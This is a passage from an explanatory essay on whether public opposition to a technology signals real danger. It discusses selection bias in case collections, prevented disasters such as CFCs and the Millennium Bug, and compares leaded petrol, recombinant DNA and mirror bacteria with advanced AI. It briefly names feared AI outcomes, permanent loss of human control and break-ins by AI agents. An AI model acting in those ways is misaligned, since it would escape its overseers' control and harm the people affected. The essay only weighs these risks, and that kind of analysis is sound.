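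Mazur's result suggests that onlookers should pay more attention to where a warning comes from than to how loud it is. The moral panic argument also looks too sweeping, since more than half of the alarms were justified. But he studied things like pesticides and food additives, whose effects researchers could measure. A published warning about superintelligence is more of a forecast, even when it comes from a university.

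### Why nobody can simply count the cases

History books are a very biased sample of technologies, because historians rarely write about harmless inventions that nobody opposed. Counting the known technologies in each of the four cells would therefore undercount that group.

Suppose there have been 1,000 inventions, divided as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that were harmful |
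|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Not opposed | 10 | 940 | about 1% |

In this imaginary world, a lack of opposition lowers the probability that an invention is harmful from 4 per cent to about 1 per cent. But historians would write about the 50 controversies and the ten unforeseen disasters, and ignore the other 940 inventions. Somebody who read all their books would find that every unopposed invention in them had been harmful, and might conclude that a lack of opposition was a very bad sign.

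Collections of cases often have a bias of this kind. The first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a European Environment Agency report, covers only things that people once wrongly thought harmless. The Pessimists Archive has the opposite bias, toward things wrongly thought dangerous. Each collection shows that people make a certain kind of mistake, but not how often they make it.

Adding the missing inventions creates another problem, because most of them tell us little about AI. Nobody expected the zip to be a catastrophe, so the lack of campaigners against it isn't informative. If 900 of the 940 were like the zip and we leave them out, 100 inventions remain, of which 40 were harmful. Of the 50 that nobody opposed, ten were harmful. A lack of opposition then halves the probability of harm, from 40 to 20 per cent, instead of cutting it by three-quarters. The、size of the reduction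 depends on which inventions we think AI resembles, and people who disagree about the danger of AI will disagree about that too.

Opponents of a technology can also prevent the harm they predict, which makes them look foolish afterwards. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987, and the ozone layer has been slowly recovering. Someone who knew only that people once panicked about the ozone layer and that it is still there might put the case in the Pessimists Archive. If eight of the 20 opposed but harmless inventions in the table were harmless only because people listened to the critics, then 38 of the 50 opposed inventions were dangerous, or 76 per cent instead of 60.

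The Millennium Bug shows how hard it can be to tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm. Programmers spent years correcting computers that stored only the last two digits of the year, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions it as a possible false alarm for future study. Some countries that had done much less work also had few serious failures, which suggests some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries often depended less on computers and could use corrections that others had paid for.

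"Little harm found" may also mean that nobody has looked hard enough. For example, an observer in 1950 would have put leaded petrol in the bottom right cell, along with the zip fastener.

### Which cases resemble AI

The cases differ in ways that affect how much opposition to expect:

| | Who paid for it | Critics among the builders | Harm that critics feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Companies | Hardly any in public | Slow poisoning |
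| Modified crops | Mostly companies | Few | Illness, damage to nature |
| Recombinant DNA | Mostly governments | Many | New diseases, perhaps epidemics |
| Mirror bacteria | Mostly governments and charities | Many | Irreversible loss of life in many species |
| Advanced AI | Mostly companies | Many | Human extinction or permanent loss of control |

Leaded petrol is the best comparison for the influence of money. Its makers could pay for research, hire experts as consultants and argue that the country's future depended on the product. AI companies are in a similar position, and Hayhurst's remark about surviving among the nations resembles current arguments about competition with China. But no single AI company controls the research as Ethyl did, and many academics and charities study the risks independently.

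The comparison fits less well for the people who build the technology. Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters to show that it was safe, although he had needed a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning. Several leaders of AI companies, by contrast, say publicly that their products might be catastrophic.

Recombinant DNA and mirror life are better comparisons in that respect. The recombinant DNA case shows that alarm among a technology's builders isn't proof of danger. The mirror life case shows that builders can be silent for years because they lack some other kind of knowledge. Both groups of scientists could also stop without losing much. Berg's colleagues lost a few months' work and had no product on the market, and hardly anybody earns a living from mirror bacteria. An AI company that stops may lose its investors and its best staff. Opposition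 is therefore more surprising inside such a company than in a university biology department, and silence is less surprising.

All four cases are less useful as guides to AI because AI is developing faster. Leaded petrol took about 25 years to become nearly universal, and the evidence against it took even longer. Companies now release new AI models every few months. A correction as slow as the one for lead could come too late for AI, even if AI's critics were as good as Patterson.

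The possibility of irreversible harm limits what AI developers can learn from Asilomar. Biologists relaxed the rules a little at a time, watched what happened, and found that their fears were exaggerated. AI developers can do the same for dangers that first appear on a small scale, such as break-ins by AI agents that people can still switch off. But if the first serious failure could be irreversible, they can't safely use this method to find out whether the critics were wrong.
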